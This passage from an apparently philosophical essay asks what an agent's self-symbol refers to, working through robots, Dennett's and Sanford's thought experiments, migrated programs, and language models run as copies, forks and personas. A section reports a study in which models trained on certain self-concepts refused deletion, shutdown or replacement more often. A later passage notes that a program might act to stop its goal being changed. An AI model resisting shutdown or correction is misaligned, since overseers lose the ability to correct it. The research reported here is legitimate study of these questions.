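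Kenton and colleagues represent such experiments by giving every variable in the causal model a second variable, its *mechanism*, which determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its rule for choosing, and the mechanism for the cheese is the 0.9. If changing the cheese's mechanism changes the mouse's rule, the mouse's choice responds to its consequences. An algorithm can use many such experiments to label some variables as decisions and others as the goals they serve. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

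This test classifies the parts of the robot arm system that pushes a box around a table better than the feedback definition does. Suppose an engineer reverses the gearing, so that a current that used to push the box left now pushes it right. The motor responds to the current as before, so it isn't an agent, although it satisfied the feedback definition. The operator sees the box going the wrong way and changes her instructions, so she is an agent. The controller is an agent if it learns to reverse the current, but not if its program is fixed.

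That last result is awkward for an account of self-symbols. Kenton and colleagues say that an existing thermostat isn't an agent, because it would keep calling for heat even if someone changed the heater into a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool. Likewise, a trained program whose behaviour no longer changes is generally not an agent, but the program and its training process together are. So if A's controller is fixed, the agent includes the process that produced the controller, and that process may have produced B's controller too. SELF in A's memory can't refer to that whole agent, because the training process isn't at bay 4.

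*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes the opposite approach and ignores how a system came about. A *POMDP*, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that acts on a world it can't fully observe. The paper proposes taking a machine and checking whether someone can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about such a world. By this test, A's fixed controller could count as an agent in its own right. But somebody has to draw the machine's boundary before the method can be applied. The method also counts some machines without outputs as agents, even though their "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

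Kenton's test requires the modeller to choose the variables in advance and to be able to measure and change each one. If the motor current and the arm's position are separate variables, the test can locate a decision in the current. It can't distinguish the controller from the arm if the modeller combines the two into a single variable called "push". So the test can identify which of the modeller's variables are decisions, which the other proposals don't do, but it can't find a decision that the modeller hasn't listed as a variable.

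### Many boundaries for one world

Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* make it easy to compare different boundaries. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) describes a frame as a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each state of the environment. Each entry is the possible world that results from that option and state. Here is a frame for robot A.

| | Aisle clear | Aisle blocked |
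|---|---|---|
| A drives | A reaches the repair bay | A hits a crate |
| A waits | A waits by a clear aisle | A waits by a blocked aisle |

Suppose instead that the agent is the robot together with the system that clears the aisle. The new frame has one column and four rows, one row for each combination of driving or waiting with a clear or blocked aisle. It contains the same four worlds, but the agent alone now determines which one occurs.

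A *morphism* relates two frames exactly. It consists of a function *g* from the options of the first agent to those of the second, and a function *k* from the states of the second environment back to those of the first, such that

*a* ⋆ *k*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f*

for every option *a* and state *f*, where ⋆ looks up the entry in the relevant table. In the example, *k* can send the single column of the larger agent's frame to "aisle clear", and *g* can send "A drives" to "A drives and the aisle is clear". Both sides then give the world where A reaches the repair bay. The same works for waiting, so the larger agent can bring about anything that the robot could with a clear aisle.

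The two frames divide the same set of possible worlds differently, and nothing in the mathematics makes either division the right one. This is not a fault in a theory meant to describe agents from many points of view, but anyone asking whether SELF includes the system that clears the aisle has to get the answer from outside the theory.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any answer depends on a choice like this. They take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to pursue them. They argue that each of these properties depends on a *reference frame*, a set of prior commitments about what counts as having that property.

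- The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of her or not, depending on what she is doing. For a learning program, the boundary could take in the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and even which behaviour is optimal may depend on the choice.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the variables in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own test.
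- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as wanting 20 degrees, and a rock as wanting to roll downhill. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
- A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the program's rule does.

Abel and colleagues make this argument philosophically, without a formal proof. It shows convincingly that people who disagree about agency may be using different frames, but it gives weaker support to their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. A frame could treat A's controller and B's left wheel as one system, but it would be a poor way to predict either robot. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible way to choose between frames, and leave the comparison to later work.

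A self-symbol also gives a theorist additional evidence about which system is the agent. The token of SELF is in A's memory, so a boundary that excludes that memory, such as one drawn around B, is a poor candidate. Several boundaries still enclose the token. If the controller learns and the arm does not, Kenton's test places the decision in the controller, but an engineer can't tell from the test whether the thing that decides weighs 1 kilogram or 40.

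## Agents whose computation, sensors and body come apart

As long as a controller stays inside its robot, it seldom matters whether SELF stands for the controller or for the whole robot, because the two are always in the same place. But someone could separate them. In *Where Am I?*, a comic story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978), surgeons separate Dennett's brain from his body.

### Dennett's brain and his first body

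The Pentagon asks Dennett to recover a warhead stuck a mile under Tulsa, Oklahoma. Its radiation damages brain tissue but apparently nothing else, so surgeons remove his brain and keep it alive in a vat in Houston. They replace each nerve they cut with a pair of radio transceivers, one on the brain and one in the empty skull. This brain gets its signals from a real body, unlike Putnam's brain in a vat.

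Dennett walks over to the vat and looks at his brain. He calls the brain Yorick and the body Hamlet, and keeps "Dennett" for himself. He believes that his thoughts occur in Yorick, yet he can't think with conviction "here I am in the vat, being stared at by my own eyes". He can make "there" refer to Mars or a freckle on his arm, but "here" always seems to mean where Hamlet is standing.

In Dennett's "Where Am I?", Yorick is the narrator's brain and Hamlet is his body. If the input link fixes what his "I" refers to, the word refers to Hamlet, whose eyes, ears and skin supply most of what he learns about himself. The same is true if the output link fixes it. Under the producer rule, "I" refers to Yorick, or to the person made up of Yorick and Hamlet.

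Dennett considers three answers to his title question:

- He is wherever Hamlet is. He rejects this because if Tom and Dick swapped brains, the man in Dick's old body would be Tom.
- He is wherever Yorick is. But suppose he robbed a bank in California and Texas locked up Yorick. If Hamlet could still take a boat to Rio, Dennett would consider himself free.
- He is wherever his point of view is. But people who handle dangerous materials with mechanical hands can shift their point of view into the sealed chamber and back, and it seems extravagant to say that they travel there.

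On the way to Tulsa he decides that he is in two places at once, like someone with one foot in Connecticut and the other in Rhode Island. This doesn't fully satisfy him, but if "I" refers to Yorick and Hamlet together, "I am thinking" and "I have two hands" can both be true.

While Dennett's body is underground, its radio links to his brain fail one by one. He goes deaf while he can still speak, then loses his voice, the use of his right hand and his sight. When the last link breaks, he seems to have gone from Oklahoma to Houston at the speed of light, and he announces that he has found a proof of the immaterial soul. But his location could change without anything travelling, just as a company with offices in Tulsa and Houston is only in Houston once it closes the Tulsa office.

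Neither link now connects him to a body. The technicians play Brahms directly into his auditory nerve, but he gets information from this only about a record, not about himself. He can still think "I am frightened". Of the three accounts, only the producer rule gives that "I" a clear referent.

Most of a year later, Dennett wakes with a new body, which he calls Fortinbras. Both links now lead to Fortinbras, but he remembers being under Tulsa, where Fortinbras presumably never was. "I was under Tulsa" would therefore be false if "I" stood for whichever body the links now lead to, but it is true if "I" stands for a person who has changed bodies.

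### The computer that falls out of step

The technicians then reveal that they built a computer copy of Yorick, called Hubert, before the first operation. Hubert has been receiving the same signals as Yorick and producing the same outputs. A master switch determines which one controls Fortinbras. Dennett flips it in the middle of a sentence and notices no difference.

While the two are in step, both receive information from Fortinbras, but only one controls its movements. The other issues commands that match those movements perfectly, but changing its commands would not affect them. Dennett regards this as himself plus a spare brain. He admits that if someone connected the spare to another body, there would be two people, "then (if not before)".

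The story ends with Dennett flipping the switch in front of an audience. A different speaker then talks through the same mouth, relieved to be free. The two brains had fallen out of sync about two weeks earlier. Since then this speaker, whose brain was disconnected, had felt everything that happened to Fortinbras without controlling any of it, and had heard his own voice say things he didn't mean.

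| Stage | Input link leads to | Output link leads to | Producer of a silent "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio links to the first body | Hamlet | Hamlet | Yorick, or Yorick with Hamlet |
| All links broken | No body | No body | Yorick |
| New body | Fortinbras | Fortinbras | The brain in use, or that brain with Fortinbras |
| Out of step, connected brain | Fortinbras | Fortinbras | The connected brain, or that brain with Fortinbras |
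| Out of step, disconnected brain | Fortinbras | No body | The disconnected brain |

The last row is strong evidence against the input link. Suppose the trapped man thinks "I am not the one who is talking". This seems plainly true, but it would be false if "I" stood for the body his senses report on, because that body, Fortinbras, is talking. Once he has control, he can say "I was trapped for two weeks". This would also be false if "I" stood for the body he now controls, since Fortinbras had been walking around and giving talks. Both sentences are true if "I" stands for the thinker who produced them.

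### Sanford's robot suit

In *Ben Neredeydim?*, the Turkish translation of his reply "Where Was I?", the philosopher David Sanford tells a similar story in which the body stays whole. His body, David, remains in Houston while a robot, Hawley, digs up the warhead. Screens over his eyes and a pair of earphones relay what the robot's cameras and microphones pick up. One membrane on his skin reproduces the feel of whatever the robot touches, and another makes the robot copy his movements and lets him feel the resistance it meets.

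Most of his information now comes from Hawley, and each of his commands moves both David's legs and Hawley's. On the simple output account, "I" therefore refers to David and Hawley together. But someone else could have operated the same robot. Sanford adds that the robot whose head and legs copied David's is now in a secret museum, and that he isn't there.

There turn out to be three robots, and the technicians switch Sanford from one to another during a game of chase, so that he seems to jump across the room. If "I" stood for the robot he was currently linked to, "I was by the far wall just now" would be false after a switch, because the new robot had been on this side of the room all along. Sanford says the sudden changes of place bothered him less than the idea of being paired with one robot after another.

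He can no longer feel himself breathe or chew, and he begins to wonder whether David still exists. He can't doubt his own existence, so he is tempted to conclude that he isn't David. That doesn't follow, just as Perry could doubt there was a bearded philosopher in the store and still be that philosopher.

Finally, the project's director tells Sanford that he will watch himself being taken apart. In a mirror he sees technicians unzip the robot's outer layers, revealing David inside. Two days earlier, while he slept, they had put the cameras directly in front of the screens over his eyes. He had been walking around in a robot costume, and he couldn't tell this from operating a robot at a distance.

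Sanford thinks it is clear where he was during those two days, but he is still puzzled about where he was while he operated a separate robot. The puzzle seems less serious for reference, because he had a living body in Houston throughout and its brain produced his thoughts. It is natural to say that he stayed there and operated a machine. Dennett's afterword to the story describes a real device of this kind. The engineer Steve Moulton put a television camera on a roof and linked it to a helmet, so that when the wearer turned his head 30 degrees, the camera turned 60. According to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, quoted in the afterword, the wearer feels as if he is on the roof, but few people would conclude that his "I" refers to the camera.

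### Waking in an unfamiliar body

In Anderson and Perlis's example of waking in a robot body, the person has permanently lost her old body, so there is no body like the one in Houston that "I" could still refer to. They expect information about the new body eventually to replace her old beliefs about herself. This could change what "I" refers to, or only her picture of herself.

They suggest in a footnote that a token may represent a thing partly because it contains information derived from that thing, varies with it, and guides actions towards it. After the operation, her self-symbol has all these relations to the robot body, which suggests that its referent has changed.

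But they also call her old beliefs "outdated", which suggests that "I" still refers to the same thing. Suppose she used to believe "I am five feet six" and now believes "I am seven feet tall". The first belief is outdated if both are about one person who has changed. If "I" used to refer to her old body and now refers to the robot, the two beliefs are about different things, and the new one does not make the old one outdated.

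Suppose the robot body spent last year working in a mine, while she spent it teaching. After the operation, she would be right to say "I taught last year" and wrong to say "I worked in a mine last year". So the new connections determine what is now true of her body, but they don't make "I" refer to something with the robot's past.

### Moving a running program

A warehouse engineer could do something similar to robot A by moving its program to a new robot, C:

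1. She pauses the program on A's controller.
2. She copies its memory to C's controller, including a record of the step it had reached, and erases the original so that only one instance remains.
3. She connects the program to C's gauges and motors.
4. The program resumes from where it stopped.

SELF could now stand for the controller running the program, the continuing process, or a robot's body. Before the move, an entry such as "SELF is at bay 4" didn't distinguish between them.

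Suppose A's battery is at 8 per cent and C's is at 90. The engineer pauses A's program just after it adopts the plan "recharge SELF". When the program resumes, it drives C to the charger and leaves A where it was. If SELF stands for the process, the plan is out of date, because the process now has plenty of power. If SELF stands for A's body, the plan is still good, but C should be towing A to the charger.

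A message can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the program, while running on A, had queued the radio message "recharge me" because A was low on power. The engineer copies the queue to C with everything else, and C's radio sends the message before the program resumes. The charging station then sends a mobile charger to C, because the message came from C's address. The message should have contained A's serial number if the aim was to protect A's battery, but if the aim was only to keep the process running, the program should have cancelled the request.

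Other entries cause different trouble:

| Entry made in A | What it depends on | Possible mistake after the move |
|---|---|---|
| "SELF promised the manager a report at noon" | The process | The program treats the promise as A's, and nobody sends the report |
| "SELF is 70 centimetres wide" | A's body | C, which is 90 centimetres wide, gets stuck between two shelves |
| "Deliver the parcel SELF is carrying" | A's body | C arrives with an empty tray |
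| "SELF overheats above 80 degrees" | A's controller | C's controller, which can stand only 70 degrees, burns out |

Steering seems to favour the view that an agent's model of itself refers to its present body. Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, describes a ship that navigates by a computer's map. The computer uses instrument readings to place a small model of the ship on the map, compares routes and chooses a course for the crew to follow. By "ship" she means the vessel, crew, instruments and computers together. If the captain moved the computer to a vessel with a deeper hull, the model would have to represent the new vessel, or the computer might choose a channel that was too shallow.

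But Ismael points out that people's maps of themselves also include their personal histories. Suppose the ship's computer logged "left Lisbon on Monday" before the move. That entry is about the old vessel's voyage, and the new vessel may never have been to Lisbon.

The program can meet both needs if SELF stands for a continuing system made up of the process and whatever body it has at the time. A process alone can't leak oil, but this system can, because its body has an oil tank. The program should then store "SELF's body is A until step 5,000 and C afterwards". It would store its promises and memories under SELF, and look up width, charge and cargo under the present body. Dennett describes himself in the same way when he treats Fortinbras as a new body and not as a new person.

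### Present links and past links

A defender of causal anchoring might reply that the history of a symbol's links fixes its referent much more than its present links do. In Kripke's account, speakers likewise refer to Gödel through a chain of earlier uses of the name. This reply explains why A's SELF doesn't start referring to B when a technician swaps their cables for an afternoon. It also covers the case where the program is paused on a disk in the engineer's van. The disk has no sensors or motors, but "SELF is leaking oil" can still be about A, because A's gauge supplied the entry.

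A problem arises when the new links are permanent. Suppose the program ran in A for a year and has now run in C for a day. If every day counts equally and SELF stands for the body with the longest record, it will stand for A for another year. Until then, "SELF is at bay 4" will be false whenever C is at bay 4 and A is somewhere else, even though the program steers C perfectly. When the year is up, SELF will start to stand for C, even though nothing happens to either robot that day.

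Giving recent links more weight shortens the delay. If the weight of each past day halves every week, A's share of the total after *w* weeks in C is about 2^(−*w*), so C overtakes A after one week. With a half-life of a month, it would take a month. Nothing about the program or the robots seems to make either half-life the right one.

Even without a permanent move, more than one candidate may have a claim based on history. Dennett imagines that Hubert has controlled Fortinbras for years, with Yorick as the spare, and that someone then gives Yorick its own body. Yorick has "causal priority" because it came first and once controlled Hamlet, while Hubert has "squatter's rights" because of its long association with Fortinbras. A theorist who appeals to history has to choose between the original link and the longest one. Dennett finds the appeal to priority too legalistic to settle which of the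 two would be him.

Gradual change adds another problem. Sanford mentions the Tin Woodman, who turns from flesh into metal over time. Suppose engineers replace one of A's ten main parts each month. If SELF refers to the body with which it has the longest history, the theorist must say whether the robot still has the same body after ten months. If someone has built another robot from the discarded parts, there are two candidates for the original body. The theorist can't use the history of the links to choose between them without a separate account of what makes a robot's body last through repairs.

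If SELF stands for the process and its present body, that question doesn't arise, because the process has continued and the new parts now belong to its body. But it must then be clear which body is present. Suppose the engineer moves A's program to C gradually, switching one sensor or motor each day. Halfway through, the program receives images from A's camera at bay 4 and drives C's wheels at bay 9. Sanford wonders whether someone whose parts were scattered like this would still feel at one with all of them, or would only receive confused signals from separate places. The program can still keep its promise to send a report, because that depends on the process. But "SELF is at bay 4" may be neither simply true nor simply false until the engineer has switched the remaining sensors and motors.

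## Copied weights and parallel instances

When the engineer moved robot A's program to robot C, she erased the original, so only one instance remained. If she had left the original running, two instances would have continued from the same memories. Companies routinely do something similar with language models. One set of weights, the numbers a network learns in training, may serve thousands of conversations at once, and the word "I" may appear in each.

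### Six candidates for a model's "I"

The word could stand for any of these:

- The *weights* are a file of numbers, which an operator can copy onto many disks.
- The *model* is the mathematical function that the weights and the network's design define. It need not be running anywhere.
- The *hardware* is a chip or server that computes this function for a time. Philosophers call it a *physical instance*.
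- The *running process* is one model's computation for one conversation, on whatever hardware. Philosophers call it a *virtual instance*.
- The *conversation*, or *thread*, continues even if the operator changes the model partway through.
- The *persona* is the character the model adopts, such as a helpful assistant.

The philosopher David Chalmers chooses among most of these in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He doesn't assume that models have minds. On his definition, a system has a *quasi-belief* that it is raining if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes it is raining. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map therefore has quasi-beliefs about the flat. Chalmers asks which thing has the quasi-beliefs that users find in a chat. His question is about what the user's "you" refers to, which is presumably also what the model's "I" refers to.

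Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out Chalmers's reasons for settling on the thread. He rejects the model because it is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. He rejects the hardware because one chip handles many conversations and one conversation may run on many chips. The running process is a better candidate, but a service may switch to a different model partway through a conversation, for instance to answer a hard question, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

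### Five cases

In this table, "one" and "two" are the numbers of things that the tokens of "I" stand for.

| Case | Descriptive account | Producer rule | Input link | Output link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two conversations in one batch on one chip | Two, but silent if the transcripts match | Two if the processes are the producers, one if the chip is | Two | Two |
| One conversation on several servers | One | One if the process survives each move, several if it doesn't | One | One |
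| A process forked in mid-task | Silent until the copies' records differ | Two after the fork, unclear for earlier tokens | Two, unless the copies share their inputs | Two, unless the copies share their outputs |
| Two instances with one merged action | Silent if their records match | Two for private notes, unclear for merged words | Two, unless the instances share their inputs | One, or silent if either command alone would be enough |
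| A transcript continued by another model | One if a thread can be a referent | Two | One | One |

### Two conversations on one chip

A chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so a server usually processes several conversations together and uses each weight it fetches for all of them. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the current internal states for two conversations and *W* is a table of weights, the chip computes *x*₁*W* and *x*₂*W* in one operation, but *x*₁ has no effect on *x*₂*W*. Each conversation also has its own *KV cache*, a store of results from earlier tokens that the network uses at every step.

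Suppose two users send the same messages in Portuguese. The harness always picks the most probable token, so the replies are identical, and each contains the sentence "I am talking to someone in Lisbon". One user is in Lisbon and the other is in Porto, so the sentence seems true in the first conversation and false in the second.

The two conversations have identical transcripts and internal states, so any description stored in one is also stored in the other. A description such as "the assistant answering these messages" helps only because "these" already refers to different messages in each. The processes differ in their channels, since one receives its text from Lisbon and sends its replies there. Separate channels therefore distinguish two copies that no stored description can, which is the strongest result for causal anchoring.

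If "I" stands for the model or the chip, the sentence is true in both conversations, just as a switchboard operator could truthfully say it to both a caller in Lisbon and a caller in Porto. But if one caller told the operator that the trains were on strike, she could warn the other, whereas nothing one user writes can affect the reply to the other user. The chip therefore isn't a single agent with two callers by Ismael's criterion, on which an agent pools information from its parts.

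Chalmers compares the problem to the TV series *Severance*, in which surgery divides a person into one personality for work and another for home. The two share a body, much as the conversations share a chip. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers as favouring a psychological view of identity for both people and AI. On this view, the number of individuals depends on how memories are connected rather than on the number of bodies.

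### One conversation on several servers

A service may process a user's first message in New York, the second in Texas and the third in California. In its third reply, the model may write "As I said earlier, the train leaves at nine". If "I" referred to the California server, the sentence would be false, because a different server produced the earlier message. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* points out that an online shopping cart also exists on many machines, but nobody concludes that the cart isn't real.

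According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights carry over from one step of the conversation to the next, which is too little for a continuing mind. He therefore calls the apparent partner in the conversation a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Keeling and Street (2026) defend the opposing view that the characters in these conversations may be continuing entities with mental states.

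Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch by pointing to the KV cache. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", they found a representation of "rabbit" active before Claude had written the first word of the line. Later steps retrieved this information and built the line towards "rabbit".

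Beckmann and Butlin qualify this reply. Operators rarely send the cache to the next server, because it is large. The new server usually rebuilds it by processing the whole transcript again, a step called *pre-filling*. Since the model is the same, the rebuilt states are almost identical. Beckmann and Butlin accept either reading, that each server runs a new virtual instance or that one virtual instance has its states rebuilt from time to time. The second fits the use of "I" better, because on the first reading "As I said earlier" would again be false in California.

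### A fork in mid-task

Suppose an agent is arranging a business trip and has written "I will buy the travel insurance". The harness then copies the agent's transcript and cache so that one instance can book the flight while another books the hotel. Both instances have the promise in their records. If each takes it as its own, the traveller gets two policies, and if each leaves it to the other, she gets none.

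Just after the fork, every stored description fits both copies equally well, as does the program text that either copy could obtain by the recursion theorem. But if one copy is connected to the airline's website and the other to the hotel's, their causal links already distinguish them. Once the airline confirms the booking, "I have booked the flight" will be true in one copy and false in the other.

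The promise itself is harder to assign to one copy. Congdon quotes Chalmers's definition of a thread as a series of instances, each the *successor* of the one before. An instance is the successor of another if the system gives it the other's conversational history as context. After a fork, one instance has two successors, so there are two threads with the same beginning. The "I" in the promise belongs to both. If only the flight copy buys the insurance, the promise is kept in one thread and broken in the other.

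One could say instead that this "I" referred only to the process before the fork. But then that process ended before anyone could buy the insurance, so nobody would have kept the promise even if the traveller got her policy. Both answers are unsatisfying. The harness can prevent the practical problem by assigning the insurance to one copy, but that doesn't settle what the earlier "I" referred to.

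### Two instances with one action

The links are weakest when instances share channels. Suppose two instances steer robot D together, each with its own camera, and the harness averages their commands. If instance 1 commands a 10-degree left turn and instance 2 commands a 20-degree right turn, D turns 5 degrees right. Changing either command would change the turn, so on the simple output account both instances' self-symbols stand for D.

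"I" can't stand for D in both instances' memories. "I ordered a left turn" is true in instance 1's memory and would be false in instance 2's, but it would have the same truth value in both if "I" stood for D each time. The separate cameras still distinguish the instances. If one camera feeds both, the input link can no longer distinguish them, even though they still issue different commands because the harness picks their output tokens at random. The producer rule can still distinguish them, at least for notes that each instance writes in its own memory.

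With another way of merging commands, the output link picks out neither instance. Suppose D stops if either instance orders a stop, and both order one. D would still stop if one command changed and the other stayed fixed, so by the earlier definition the pair controls the stop but neither instance does alone.

The producer rule has its own difficulty when the merged output is text. Suppose that at some point instance 1 gives the word "I" a probability of 0.6 and instance 2 gives it 0.2. The harness could merge them in either of two ways:

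- It could average the probabilities and pick a word using the result, which gives "I" a probability of ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.4.
- It could toss a coin to choose an instance and then pick a word using that instance's probabilities. This also gives "I" a probability of 0.4.

With the coin, one instance produced the word, and the chance that it was instance 1 is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. With averaging, the two produced it jointly. Someone who saw only the text couldn't tell which method the harness had used, however much she read, so it would be odd if the meaning of "I" depended on the method. The word probably stands for the pair, as an opinion can belong to a court and not to any one of its judges. But then whether two instances count as one speaker depends on something besides which instance produced each token.

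### A transcript that changes hands

When an operator switches models, the second model can't use the first one's KV cache, because the stored numbers work only with the network that computed them. It has to build its own cache from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a switch just after Claude has written "His hunger" in a line it was going to end with "rabbit". The new model might end the line with "habit" instead. They conclude that the conversation has involved two minds in succession, whereas on Chalmers's thread view, there is one interlocutor throughout.

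The two views differ over the sentence "I began that line". When the second model writes it, the sentence is true if "I" refers to the thread and false if "I" refers to the process that produced the sentence. The second model may well make such a claim, because the earlier messages appear under its own Assistant header, and Li and colleagues found that some models attribute text to themselves based on the header. The input and output links support the thread reading, because the same user still sends the messages and receives the replies. The producer rule supports Beckmann and Butlin's view.

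Different sentences seem to support different views. "I promised not to reveal the ending" is useful for the second model to write if the first model made the promise, since the user expects someone to keep it. "I had 'habit' in mind when I began the line" is false on either view, because the process that began the line was heading for "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin mention Murray Shanahan's suggestion that what a model's "I" refers to may vary with context. That may be right, but a user who reads "I promised" and "I had in mind" in one reply would expect "I" to refer to the same thing in both.

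Congdon goes further and imagines GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet writing a text together, taking turns token by token. He hasn't tried it, but he expects the text to be coherent. He concludes that if threads exist at all, each token is the product of the context and the weights used for that token alone. Under the producer rule, the two occurrences of "I" in "I think I agree" might then refer to different models. Few readers would understand the sentence that way, which counts against applying the rule to individual tokens.

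### Personas

Beckmann and Butlin propose two more candidates. On the *instance-persona view*, the mind is a persona within one virtual instance. On the *model-persona view*, it is a persona that a model can adopt in many conversations. They take a persona to be a stable set of dispositions that one can recognise when it reappears, so not every role a model plays is a persona.

Their evidence comes from *persona vectors*, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Adding activity along an "evil" direction makes a model behave badly in many unrelated contexts. In another study, researchers had three open models play 275 roles, such as librarian, ghost and demon. In one model, just four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between the roles. Activity along a direction that tracks how much the model likes a task also depends on the persona. When the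 task is writing a phishing email, this activity is weak in the model's usual assistant persona and strong in an evil one.

This is good evidence that personas have a real basis inside the network, but a persona is a poor referent for "I". If "I" referred to the same assistant persona in both Portuguese conversations, "I am talking to someone in Lisbon" would also be true when written in the Porto conversation. The instance-persona view avoids this problem but has another when a user's prompt changes the persona within a conversation. A model that has become rude might write "I was polite to you this morning", which would be false if "I" referred to the rude persona, because that persona wasn't active this morning. People can say such things truthfully about themselves, because a change of character doesn't usually change who is speaking.

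### Training a model to be its weights

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained separate versions of each of five open-weight models to say that "I" stands for the model's weights, its running instance, its whole model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the model was and when it would end. They removed anything that expressed a wish, a value judgement or an intention.

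The training changed what the models chose in hypothetical scenarios. When a maintainer proposed deleting every copy of the current weights, the "weights" versions were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to refuse. The "instance" versions were 52 points more likely to refuse to let their process end. The versions also differed over whether an identical deployment elsewhere was "me" and whether to let another deployment replace them.

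| Version | Says an identical deployment is "me" | Accepts replacement by an identical deployment | Accepts replacement by an unrelated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preference | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The new descriptions changed the models' choices without necessarily changing what "I" refers to, though a defender of the descriptive account could claim that they did both. The madman Heimson might guard Hume's reputation as if it were his own, but his "I" would still refer to Heimson. Similarly, a "weights" version may have acquired a belief about itself, true or false, that guides what it protects. If it were serving the user in Porto, "I am talking to someone in Lisbon" would sound just as wrong after the training as before.

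The comparison with Heimson is imperfect because his body settles who he is, while several candidates for a model's "I" remain plausible even after one has traced all the channels. A developer might then settle the matter by deciding which candidate the word should stand for.

Another scenario tried to separate concern for the referent from concern for spreading the self-description. The model configured a successor that either kept the model's referent or got a different one, and that either was or wasn't trained to identify with that referent. The "family", "goal" and "preference" versions chose identity training without their own referent in only 2 or 3% of answers, and kept their referent in at least 94%. The original models followed the same pattern when asked about their preferences, so the versions' training probably didn't create it. All these results are stated choices from a fixed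 list, so they don't show what a model would do if it could act. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once.

### Dr. Evil's duplicate

A copy may also not know which copy it is. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Adam Elga imagines that Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, learns that someone has made a duplicate of him. The duplicate is in a replica of the battlestation and has exactly the same experiences. Its makers will torture it unless it surrenders.

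Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now consider himself equally likely to be Dr. Evil or the duplicate. This follows from a *principle of indifference*, by which someone who knows that another person in his world has experiences he can't tell apart from his own should give equal probability to being either of them. Suppose the real Dr. Evil would lose 10 units of whatever he values by surrendering, and the duplicate would lose 100 by being tortured. His expected loss is ½ × 100 = 50 if he refuses and ½ × 10 = 5 if he surrenders. With these numbers, he should surrender if the probability that he is the duplicate is above 1/11.

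Elga distinguishes Dr. Evil's doubt from ordinary scepticism. Someone who wonders whether the world is an illusion can think it very unlikely. Dr. Evil knows that the duplicate exists, so he knows what the world is like and is unsure only of his place in it, as Lewis's two gods are.

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Brian Weatherson objects that indifference principles usually involve confusing *risk*, where one knows the odds, with *uncertainty*, where one doesn't. Dr. Evil may have no idea how likely he is to be the duplicate, which is different from thinking the chance is one half. Weatherson also argues that these principles tend to lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical situations, and he finds difficulties in Elga's concept of evidence.

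The dispute concerns only identification, since "I am on the moon" is already true when Dr. Evil thinks it and false when the duplicate does. The same holds if an engineer restarts one saved state of robot A's program ten times, once in the real warehouse and nine times in exact simulations. By Elga's principle, each instance should give "SELF is in the real warehouse" a probability of 10%, even though the sentence is true in one instance and false in the other nine.

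### What a copied goal is about

Copying a selfish program also raises the question of whose interests it serves. Suppose A's program has the goal "keep SELF's battery charged", and an engineer copies it into B. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai lists three ways to design a selfish agent, two of which give different answers to that question.

In one design, the goal contains a detailed description of the agent that is fixed from the start. If the description is "the robot with serial number 0417", which is A's number, the copy in B will try to keep A charged, even if that runs B's battery flat. A comment on *Where do selfish values come from?* points out that selfishness in the usual sense is concern for one particular individual, and that an agent can have this concern without being that individual. On this view, B's program has a consistent goal that is about another robot.

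In the other design, the goal changes as the agent makes observations. For example, the goal might at first apply to every robot that could be running the program, and stop applying to a robot once the program has observed something that the robot hasn't. When A's camera shows bay 4 and B's shows bay 9, each copy's goal comes to apply only to the robot running that copy.

Under this design, a program's later choices can conflict with its current goal. Suppose the charging station will offer A a choice between 1 unit of charge for itself and 10 units for B. Before the robots' cameras show anything different, the program's goal includes charge for both robots, so it favors A choosing the 10 units. Once the cameras differ, the goal of A's copy no longer includes B's charge, so that copy takes the 1 unit. A program that predicted this would have a reason to prevent its goal from changing. Theorists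 say that such a goal isn't *reflectively consistent*.

A causally anchored self-symbol, unlike a fixed description, refers to a different agent in each copy. The engineer copies the words "keep SELF's battery charged" exactly, but they refer to A's battery in A and B's battery in B, so A and B have different goals. If they then compete for the last free charger, neither has malfunctioned. If the engineer wanted both copies to look after A, she should have written A's serial number in place of SELF.
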